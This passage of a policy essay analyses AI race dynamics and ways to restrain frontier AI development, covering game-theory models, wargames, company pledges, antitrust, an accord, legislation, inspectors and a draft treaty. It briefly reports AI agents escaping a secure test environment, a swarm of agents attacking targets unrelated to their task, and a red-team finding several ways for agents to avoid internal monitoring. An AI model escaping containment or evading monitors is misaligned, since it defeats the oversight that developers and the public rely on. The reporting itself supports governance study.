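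Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. They assign payoffs of 10 to each side for mutual restraint, 1 to each for a mutual race, 2 to a lone racer and 0 to a lone cooperator. (Their table swaps the last two, which would make cooperation best whatever the rival does and contradict their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. But their argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, and a milder preference for restraint can require far more trust, such as the 97% above.

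In another of their examples, which better explains why a frightened state would race, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would mean either loss of control or Chinese domination, and it considers both as bad as extinction. If it cares only about survival and has no wish to dominate anybody, it still builds, because the 10% risk of losing control is lower than the 20% risk from China. It would hold back if inspections or assurances brought the risk from China below 10%.

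This argument has two weak points. First, the people who decide whether to race may be the ones who would hold the concentrated power, so they may see the third danger as a benefit. Second, the argument covers only a successor that brings sudden military dominance. A company might instead build a successor somewhat better than the imitators to win customers. This offers a smaller prize but looks much less frightening to the company, so it may be more tempting than a leap to superintelligence.

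*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about fear. In its model of a race for AGI, the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a player deploys. In the two-party example, if the rival is certain to build, building is worth 60(1 − *p*) and holding back is worth 20(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of catastrophe. The danger reduces both values by the same proportion, so building is three times as good whether *p* is 1% or 99%. In the model, a larger catastrophe only worsens the outcome and widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which rational players deploy at an expected loss.

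In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by contrast, a high enough risk makes pausing each state's best response. The risk required depends on the gap in capability between the two states. The paper also describes "preemption", where a race is the only stable outcome even if both states know it will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other's head start more than ruin. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two states are equally capable. The paper uses a risk estimate of 15%, which would still produce a prisoner's dilemma in the example above.

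The two papers differ less than they seem to. Fear of disaster can hold a party back if it thinks its rival might also hold back. Once it is sure the rival will build, more fear won't stop it, unless its own project would clearly add to the danger.

Grace uses historical examples to argue against treating that decision as settled. Countries with quite different cultures have mostly avoided cloning people and altering their genes, apparently without an explicit agreement, even though the work might have made them more competitive. A scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people tend to think. The examples show that nations can forgo valuable technologies for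 decades. But they are poor evidence about a technology that governments fear would let a rival overpower them within a year, because no government feared that about human cloning.

### What imitators do to the value of waiting

Unlike most arms control, restraint here leaves the parties with something good to use in the meantime. If imitators cure diseases and do a lot of the world's work, mutual restraint might be worth 85 instead of 70. The threshold then falls from 30% to 15%, so even a party with only moderate fears has a reason to keep its promise.

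The same success may also make people less afraid of stronger AI. After some years, most people would have worked with AI that behaved much like a decent colleague, and they might expect the next model to be a better one. Their experience would be a poor guide, because it would come from systems trained to copy people, while the successor would usually be trained for results. Suppose a party put the danger at 35% before it had imitators and puts it at 10% after ten good years with them. Building alone is now worth 90 to it, more than the 85 it gets from waiting. The imitators made waiting more valuable but still led the party to break its promise, even though successors were no safer.

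A restraint that works also prevents the incidents that would show why it is needed. When Amodei called for slower progress, he pointed to a swarm of agents that had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Developers who ran only imitators would seldom see such incidents, so they would have to keep believing in the danger based on theory, old incidents and whatever experiments the agreement allowed.

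Waiting also has drawbacks, which lower the 70. Carlsmith reasons that if safe superintelligence would prevent most deaths, each year of delay lets about 0.75% of the people alive die. Delay also leaves the world exposed to other catastrophes that could end civilization, such as engineered pandemics, and he puts that risk at 0.1% a year. Another year of waiting is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve that for some years, but perhaps not for decades. Nick Bostrom, whose 2026 analysis he discusses, counts only the interests of people now alive and generally favors a delay of a few years at most.

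The value of mutual restraint is therefore high while each year of research brings a real gain in safety, and it falls when progress stalls. If it drops from 70 to 60, the threshold rises to 40%, and a party that was content to wait at the start may no longer be.

Carlsmith's biggest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator can approve or forbid AI without owning any, much as aviation authorities certify planes without building them. Rival states have no neutral regulator above them, so restraint tends to push development into a single joint project or to rely on one dominant state to police the rest. He also warns that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states, for instance by regulating at home when the others don't, or by giving them time to catch up. An international body that approves new models might have to examine the leader's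 most valuable methods, and the leader would expect them to leak.

The example with two equal parties leaves out this last problem. A leader may lose its lead during a pause and value restraint at 60, while the follower gains time and values it at 80. A strict freeze can instead give the follower less to gain, by fixing it in second place. Either way, the party that gains less from restraint needs less inducement to break its promise. Carlsmith still favors building the means to slow down and thinks that even a few extra years would be valuable, but he doesn't regard restraint as good in every form or regardless of its drawbacks.

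### How people play

Two groups of researchers have studied games about AI races. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise, two teams usually play the US and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research effort, openly or in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. At least 39 included experts in AI or its governance.

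No team ever delayed "radically transformative AI", the most advanced kind in the game, because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. Players acting as companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it in their own research. Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly were rare. When players made one, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity tried to cheat. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

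These figures are not estimates of real-world rates. The three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on its events and wrote the paper, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules set victory conditions, and dice rolls often determined whether the final AI was safe. Asking players privately about cheating may also have given them the idea, and players who gamble with humanity in a game face no real danger. But many of these players knew the arguments about AI risk well, and knowing them didn't make anyone wait. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw the best prospects in games where the players recognized the problem early and built up trust and verification over years of game time.

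Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used a simpler race with real money. They recruited people online, paired them up, and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. In each round both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could have a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

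From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no difference, contrary to the preregistered hypothesis. Players' general taste for gambling did not predict their choices either.

The payoffs may explain why a maximum risk of 90% didn't deter people. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe would get about 7 on average. But a player who chose Unsafe just once, against a rival who never did, would win outright with only a 10% risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 units. This made the first breach very tempting, even though both players would do much worse if they kept choosing Unsafe.

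The rival's previous move best predicted a player's choice. In a simple version of the statistical model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often in some versions of the analysis, but the effect was barely significant in one and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, and they don't present either as proof of cause and effect.

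The experiment also leaves out the central feature of the problem, which is that a setback in a race to build successors would hurt the rival and everyone else too. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, so these players had more reason to be careful than a selfish player would have in that race. The players also saw each other's moves after every round, so detection was perfect, but a player seen choosing Unsafe faced no penalty except whatever the rival did next.

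## Restraining companies within one country: pledges, inspectors and law

A government can inspect the companies on its territory and punish those that break the rules, so restraint should be easier to arrange within one country than between rival states. Most of the leading developers are in the United States. In September 2026 the heads of several of them said publicly that AI progress should slow down, and the government mostly left the companies to arrange this themselves.

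### One company's promise

If one company stops building stronger models while its rivals continue, it soon starts losing ground. Customers who want the most capable model go to a rival, and researchers who want to work on the strongest systems may follow, taking their knowledge with them. Investors are paying for growth, and a promise never to build the next model would take away much of it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock-market listing laid out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that holds back also has less income to spend on compute, so its lead shrinks.

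Staying private relieves only some of the pressure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed its public listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But at the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return.

Amodei thinks a careful company can lead its rivals to be more careful too, which he calls a "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates name a practice only to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters.

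Setting an example suits practices that a rival can copy without giving up a product, such as publishing a safety report. A rival that gave up stronger AI would lose as much as the first company did. Amodei says the leading company has the most influence on the others, and a company that stops at human level won't lead for long.

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Several of these frameworks let the company relax its precautions if rivals don't take similar ones. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the danger. Google DeepMind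 says in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that its use of the precautions may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) was stricter and committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

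Matching a rival makes sense in an assurance game, but a company that promises to match should also promise to hold back when its rivals do. These companies reserve the right to relax their restraints if a rival races ahead, but make much weaker commitments about what they will do if every rival holds back.

### The employees' statement and Amodei's plan

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about this pressure. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and several senior people at Google. They said that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that society "may need the option to buy time", and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance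 tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

The signers asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown. They proposed no date and no limit on any model, and they promised nothing on behalf of their employers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, an Associated Press story (Huamani, 2026), later described the statement as calling for a global effort to slow automated AI development, which goes further than the text does. The modest request probably made it easier to collect signatures at competing companies, since people could sign while disagreeing about when, or whether, to slow down.

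Some signers wanted more. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI called for coordination to slow the race, because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps:

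1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside inspectors ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
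3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone. The second and third steps can't begin with one company.

In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable". By September he had changed his mind. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have been of little use, because researchers could have learned little about deception or cheating from the weak models of the time. They can learn a lot from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

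That reasoning is awkward for a plan that relies on imitators, because researchers learn most about the danger from optimization-trained models. A restraint could deal with this by letting developers keep studying the optimization-trained models they already have, as long as nobody trained stronger ones.

Other AI company leaders responded within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but added that "the details need working through". Berkowitz pointed out that the companies had yet to show that they agreed on what "slow" means. Three days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI would slow down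 without waiting for Congress, and that Altman, like Amodei, distinguished pacing from stopping.

Such statements would do very little in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game they can help by changing what each company expects the others to do. The endorsements may have done that a little, but there was no agreed limit, so nobody could say what a company had to do to honor them.

Critics doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official who still advises the president on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favor the companies already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But he noted that Anthropic was winning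 the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questioned whether the industry should police itself. A general slowdown would help a leader keep its place, which is a reason to have someone else set the limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is unnecessary.

### Competition law

Companies would lose much less business by holding back if they pledged to do so jointly, because customers would have no stronger model to switch to. Competition law exists largely to prevent agreements that deprive customers of better alternatives. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, outright. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

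Safety doesn't fit easily into that comparison. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Shared methods of testing models are fairly easy to defend, since they leave each company free to sell what it likes. A promise by all the leading companies to sell only human-level imitators would be harder to defend, because they would be agreeing to withhold a better product.

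On September 18, six days after the endorsements, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. According to Huamani, they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

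The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove that several public reactions to an essay amount to an agreement, because competitors may act alike without one. But a restraint would need an agreement with definite terms to work, which is what the plaintiffs allege. The case against the companies becomes stronger as they specify more clearly what each must give up.

Amodei had written that the government should mediate such talks or at least make them possible, and OpenAI asked Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would break the law (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*). AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two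 federal antitrust agencies, doubted that companies seeking both more regulation and an antitrust exemption were sincere (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), antitrust specialists from across the political spectrum considered an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities. Virtually none wanted Congress to write a special antitrust exemption, and one recalled how often industries had used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The most common view was that existing law was adequate but that guidance would help. For example, the Justice Department could issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*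 that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

A business review letter would reassure companies that the Justice Department didn't plan to bring an antitrust case against them, but their customers could still sue. A law that sets the same limit for every company avoids this problem, because a company that obeys it hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals. One of the Chamber's experts preferred a law, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives.

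### The White House accord

The administration chose a voluntary text. On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of terms followed by a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a company training and deploying leading models should have:

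1. Internal controls monitor the models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

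The accord is better than a plain promise to be careful, because it covers training and gives outsiders a role. But all four layers concern how a company supervises its models, and none restricts how capable the next model may be. A company could build a more capable successor and still comply, as long as it monitored the model well and passed its audit. The outside auditor also has a narrower job than Amodei's embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company day to day and look at its commitments and training methods as well as its controls.

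The accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open turning the measures into law later. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", as Basu reports. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. An invitation from the White House doesn't in itself protect such meetings from an antitrust suit, so the companies have good reason not to discuss there which of them should build what.

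### Amodei's principles for legislation

Two days before Amodei's September essay, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. On November 30, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole.

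These would be minimum standards. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei argues that states should remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and that companies that obey the new law should still be open to lawsuits for harm caused by their carelessness. Both men think liability is not enough on its own, partly because a court can't take more from a company than the company is worth. The threat of a lawsuit therefore can't make it weigh the full harm of a catastrophe.

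An Anthropic proposal, summarized in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, shows what the first three principles might require in practice. Large developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would keep companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. This matters because an evaluator who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. The rules would at first apply above a training compute threshold and later above an ability threshold, since the compute needed for a dangerous model is likely to fall.

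Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first reason concerns other states, so no domestic rule can answer it. The imitator plan partly answers the second, because people would keep getting the benefits of human-level AI while they waited. The real disagreement is over the third. A speed limit is enough for someone who thinks careful companies can make each new model safe if they have time, but a ceiling on ability makes sense to people who doubt that anyone yet knows how to make a much stronger system safe.

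Mowshowitz, one of the doubters, complains that Amodei asserts with little argument that competent work and moderate caution can make the risk very small. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he calls even Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. That makes the race to the top a poor strategy, since Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also draws its rivals into a race toward superintelligence. He points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

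Neither man's view was close to becoming law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes federal legislation as largely stalled. Stanton expects this to change somewhat when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though the president could still resist a bill.

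### Models released after the endorsements

The companies went on releasing stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol the same month. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI gives both Astra models its "Critical" rating for cyber abilities. The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral had released the weights of its Large 4 model in late October, which lets anyone download and modify the model. Amazon, which hadn't signed the White House accord, released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, according to The Rundown AI.

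None of this breaks a promise to pace, because Amodei's version of pacing lets companies keep training and releasing models. The developers had also probably done much of the work before September. But the releases show how little the endorsements ruled out. Without an agreed measure of progress, outsiders can't tell whether a company has slowed by a fifth or not at all.

OpenAI paused training for a second time in late September after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment, Fortune reported. So a company will sometimes stop voluntarily, at least for a short while and after an accident. It's much harder to maintain a pause for years when nothing has gone wrong.

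### What an inspector can certify

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and outside reviews from October give some idea of what they can find out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the claim as a best guess. But the reviewers agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

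If inspectors judge a model safe mostly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, they can't give the same assurance about a stronger one. This supports a ceiling on ability over a promise to build stronger models carefully, because a ceiling would preserve the inspectors' best evidence of safety, which is the models' limited ability.

The review also shows why access matters. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In another case, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks with deep access testing how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it uses internally. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI wasn't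 monitoring its reinforcement-learning runs when the tests began, which nobody could have discovered by testing a released model. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

An inspector enforcing a restraint to imitators would have an easier job than METR had. Whether a system is safe is a hard scientific question, while whether a company trained a system for results is mostly a question about its records. The finished model may not reveal the answer, since DeepSeek gave R1 a human-sounding style on purpose. But reinforcement learning needs tasks, a source of reward and many hours on many chips, and someone with an employee's access could look for all of these. The inspector would still depend on the company to disclose every site where it trains models. (Finding chips that a company has hidden is a different job.)

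METR has now reviewed the internal work of two direct competitors. Inspectors in that position would have to keep each company's progress secret from the other, because in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, rivals act more recklessly when they know each other's progress.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors are backed by a government that can order a bank to change course. Evaluators invited by a company can report a breach but can't stop it, and a company that withdraws the invitation breaks only a pledge, not a law.

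### What governments can already reach

A successor can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. It might escape during training, or the company might use it to build the next model. A law that applies only at release comes too late to prevent either, so the most important feature of each legal tool is how early in development it applies.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what may go to foreign countries and foreign nationals, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump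 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) recounts these events and describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

The episode shows that the US government can act against a leading developer quickly, without a new statute or the company's consent. It is less useful as a model for restraint, because the department acted against two finished models and early access under the order is also tied to release. In principle, export controls can apply within a company, because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, and leading developers employ many foreigners. Using them to forbid a training run by an all-American team would require a much broader reading of the law. Companies also need to know in advance what a restraint forbids, and in early November, according to The Information, the administration was still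 refusing to disclose information about its testing framework.

People disagree about how much further the government could go under existing law. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI above a specified level of ability. Unlike the June order, that definition covers building as well as selling. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose pacing on American companies today with very little setup. One reader objected that no law lets anyone do so. The June withdrawal gives some support to the AI Futures Project's view on release, but it doesn't settle whether the government could restrict training.

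California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in covering internal use. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which would help expose a secret successor. But its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company hoping to be worth $2 trillion, and it gives the state no power to stop a training run or a release.

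The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

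However, the Act's reach depends on the European market. It exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, and it is unclear how far its duties extend to a model that a company only uses internally. An American company that kept a successor for its own researchers in California would face little risk of EU enforcement.

| Tool | Training | Internal use | Release | Can it stop a successor? |
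|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company monitors it | Not singled out | The company monitors it | No |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Can inspect | Can inspect | Can inspect | No, they can only report |
| June executive order | No | No | Voluntary early access | No |
| US export controls | Doubtful | Perhaps, through foreign staff | Yes | Its release, as in June |
| SB 53 | Indirectly, through the published framework | Regular risk summaries | Published information about the model | No |
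| EU AI Act | Notice once compute passes the threshold | Unclear | Testing and risk reduction | Its sale in the EU |

The tools that reach furthest into a company mostly produce information, while those that can stop something do so when a product is sold. A domestic restraint would need both inspectors who see training as it happens and an authority that can halt it on their evidence. Berkowitz reports that Senator Bernie Sanders is pushing for a measure this strong, a forced pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal.

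Even a law like that would bind only companies within one country's reach. Amodei accepts that this limits his own plan, arguing that if democracies slow down by more than their companies' lead over authoritarian states, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. If that lead were as short as o1's over R1, by his reasoning the United States could slow down by only about four months, but a plan to live with imitators until stronger AI is safe might take many years.

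## What an agreement between states would have to contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Relying on imitators for longer than that requires an agreement that covers nearly every country.

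All four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and their report includes a draft of such an agreement, with fifteen articles and commentary. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, for decades if necessary. They weren't trying to protect imitators, so their draft is a useful test of whether a general ban would also protect them.

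### Who would join, and why others would follow

The United States and China would sign first and together form an Executive Council to govern the agreement. They could later offer seats to other states with enough influence over AI. Scher and colleagues chose a small council because rules for a fast-moving technology may need to change quickly.

Other countries would join mainly to get chips. Only members could own large clusters of AI chips or run the factories that make the chips. Members would normally approve chip sales to each other and refuse them to everyone else. An outsider could still rent computing power in a member country, under monitoring, unless the members decided to end such rentals. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offers a similar bargain, since states that accept inspection get access to peaceful nuclear technology. For states that still refuse to join, the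 draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

This bargain works better on countries that have to buy their chips than on those that supply them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Both governments would have a lot of leverage but, at first, no vote. Taiwan couldn't easily sign, because China claims it as a province. Scher and colleagues point to the example of the NPT. Taiwan hasn't joined the treaty but says it follows its principles, and it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

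The agreement would restrict chipmaking machines more strictly than chips. Even a sale between members would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country might otherwise join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

### What would happen to imitators

Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell before training whether a system will be able to do that, so their draft agreement would cap training compute at 10²⁴ FLOP, set a lower cap on further training of existing models, and ban some research. It would treat anyone who exceeds the caps without permission as trying to build superintelligence. People could still use existing models, and developers could still build specialized systems, such as ones for medical diagnosis.

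The draft defines a training run to include both imitation and training for results, and it does not distinguish between them. How it treats a run depends on the run's size and whether it took place before or after the agreement began.

Imitators already in use on that date could therefore stay in use, but so could every optimization-trained model. If states had signed in early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra could have stayed in service. Scher and colleagues wrote when running the existing models didn't obviously seem dangerous, but they warned that once someone had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control use as well as training. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the cyber abilities of its Astra models suggests that this point is at least close.

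A new imitator would be in a weaker position than an old optimization-trained model. If it needed more compute than the cap allows, its developer would have to ask for an exemption. The Coalition Technical Body, which would run the agreement day to day, could grant exemptions for activities that its Director-General considers safe. The draft mentions safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Imitators could be added only if the Director-General accepted an argument like Cohen and Hutter's that they are safe.

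For medium-sized runs below the cap, developers could use only techniques on an approved list. This is the closest the draft comes to the restraint the imitator plan needs, because the agency could approve learning to predict people and leave reinforcement learning off the list. The agency would also have to check the training data for systems that learn by predicting a stronger AI, as Leela's new chess network did. It could do so because the draft requires developers to show inspectors all the code and data before training starts.

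The draft has no test of whether a system is more capable than the imitators in use. An American and a Chinese inspector in the data center would both have to approve each medium-sized run in writing. The American and Chinese governments could each also veto the agency's decisions. In practice, a planned system would count as a successor whenever either government objected. A French company such as Mistral would need both inspectors' signatures, and France would have no vote. The United States or China could also refuse a harmless imitator just to hold back a competitor. The developer's government could complain to the Executive Council, but the state that had refused would have a veto there too.

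### Vetoes, disputes and the way out

The Executive Council acts only by consensus, which Scher and colleagues see as protection against pressure to relax the limits. But a fixed cap on compute gets weaker as training methods improve, so the cap has to be lowered repeatedly to keep the restraint equally strong. The Director-General could lower it at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. One government could therefore let the restraint weaken by withholding its consent. It would be safer to let an emergency cut stand until both governments agreed to reverse it.

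A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation didn't satisfy the accuser, the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. But this too would require consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes.

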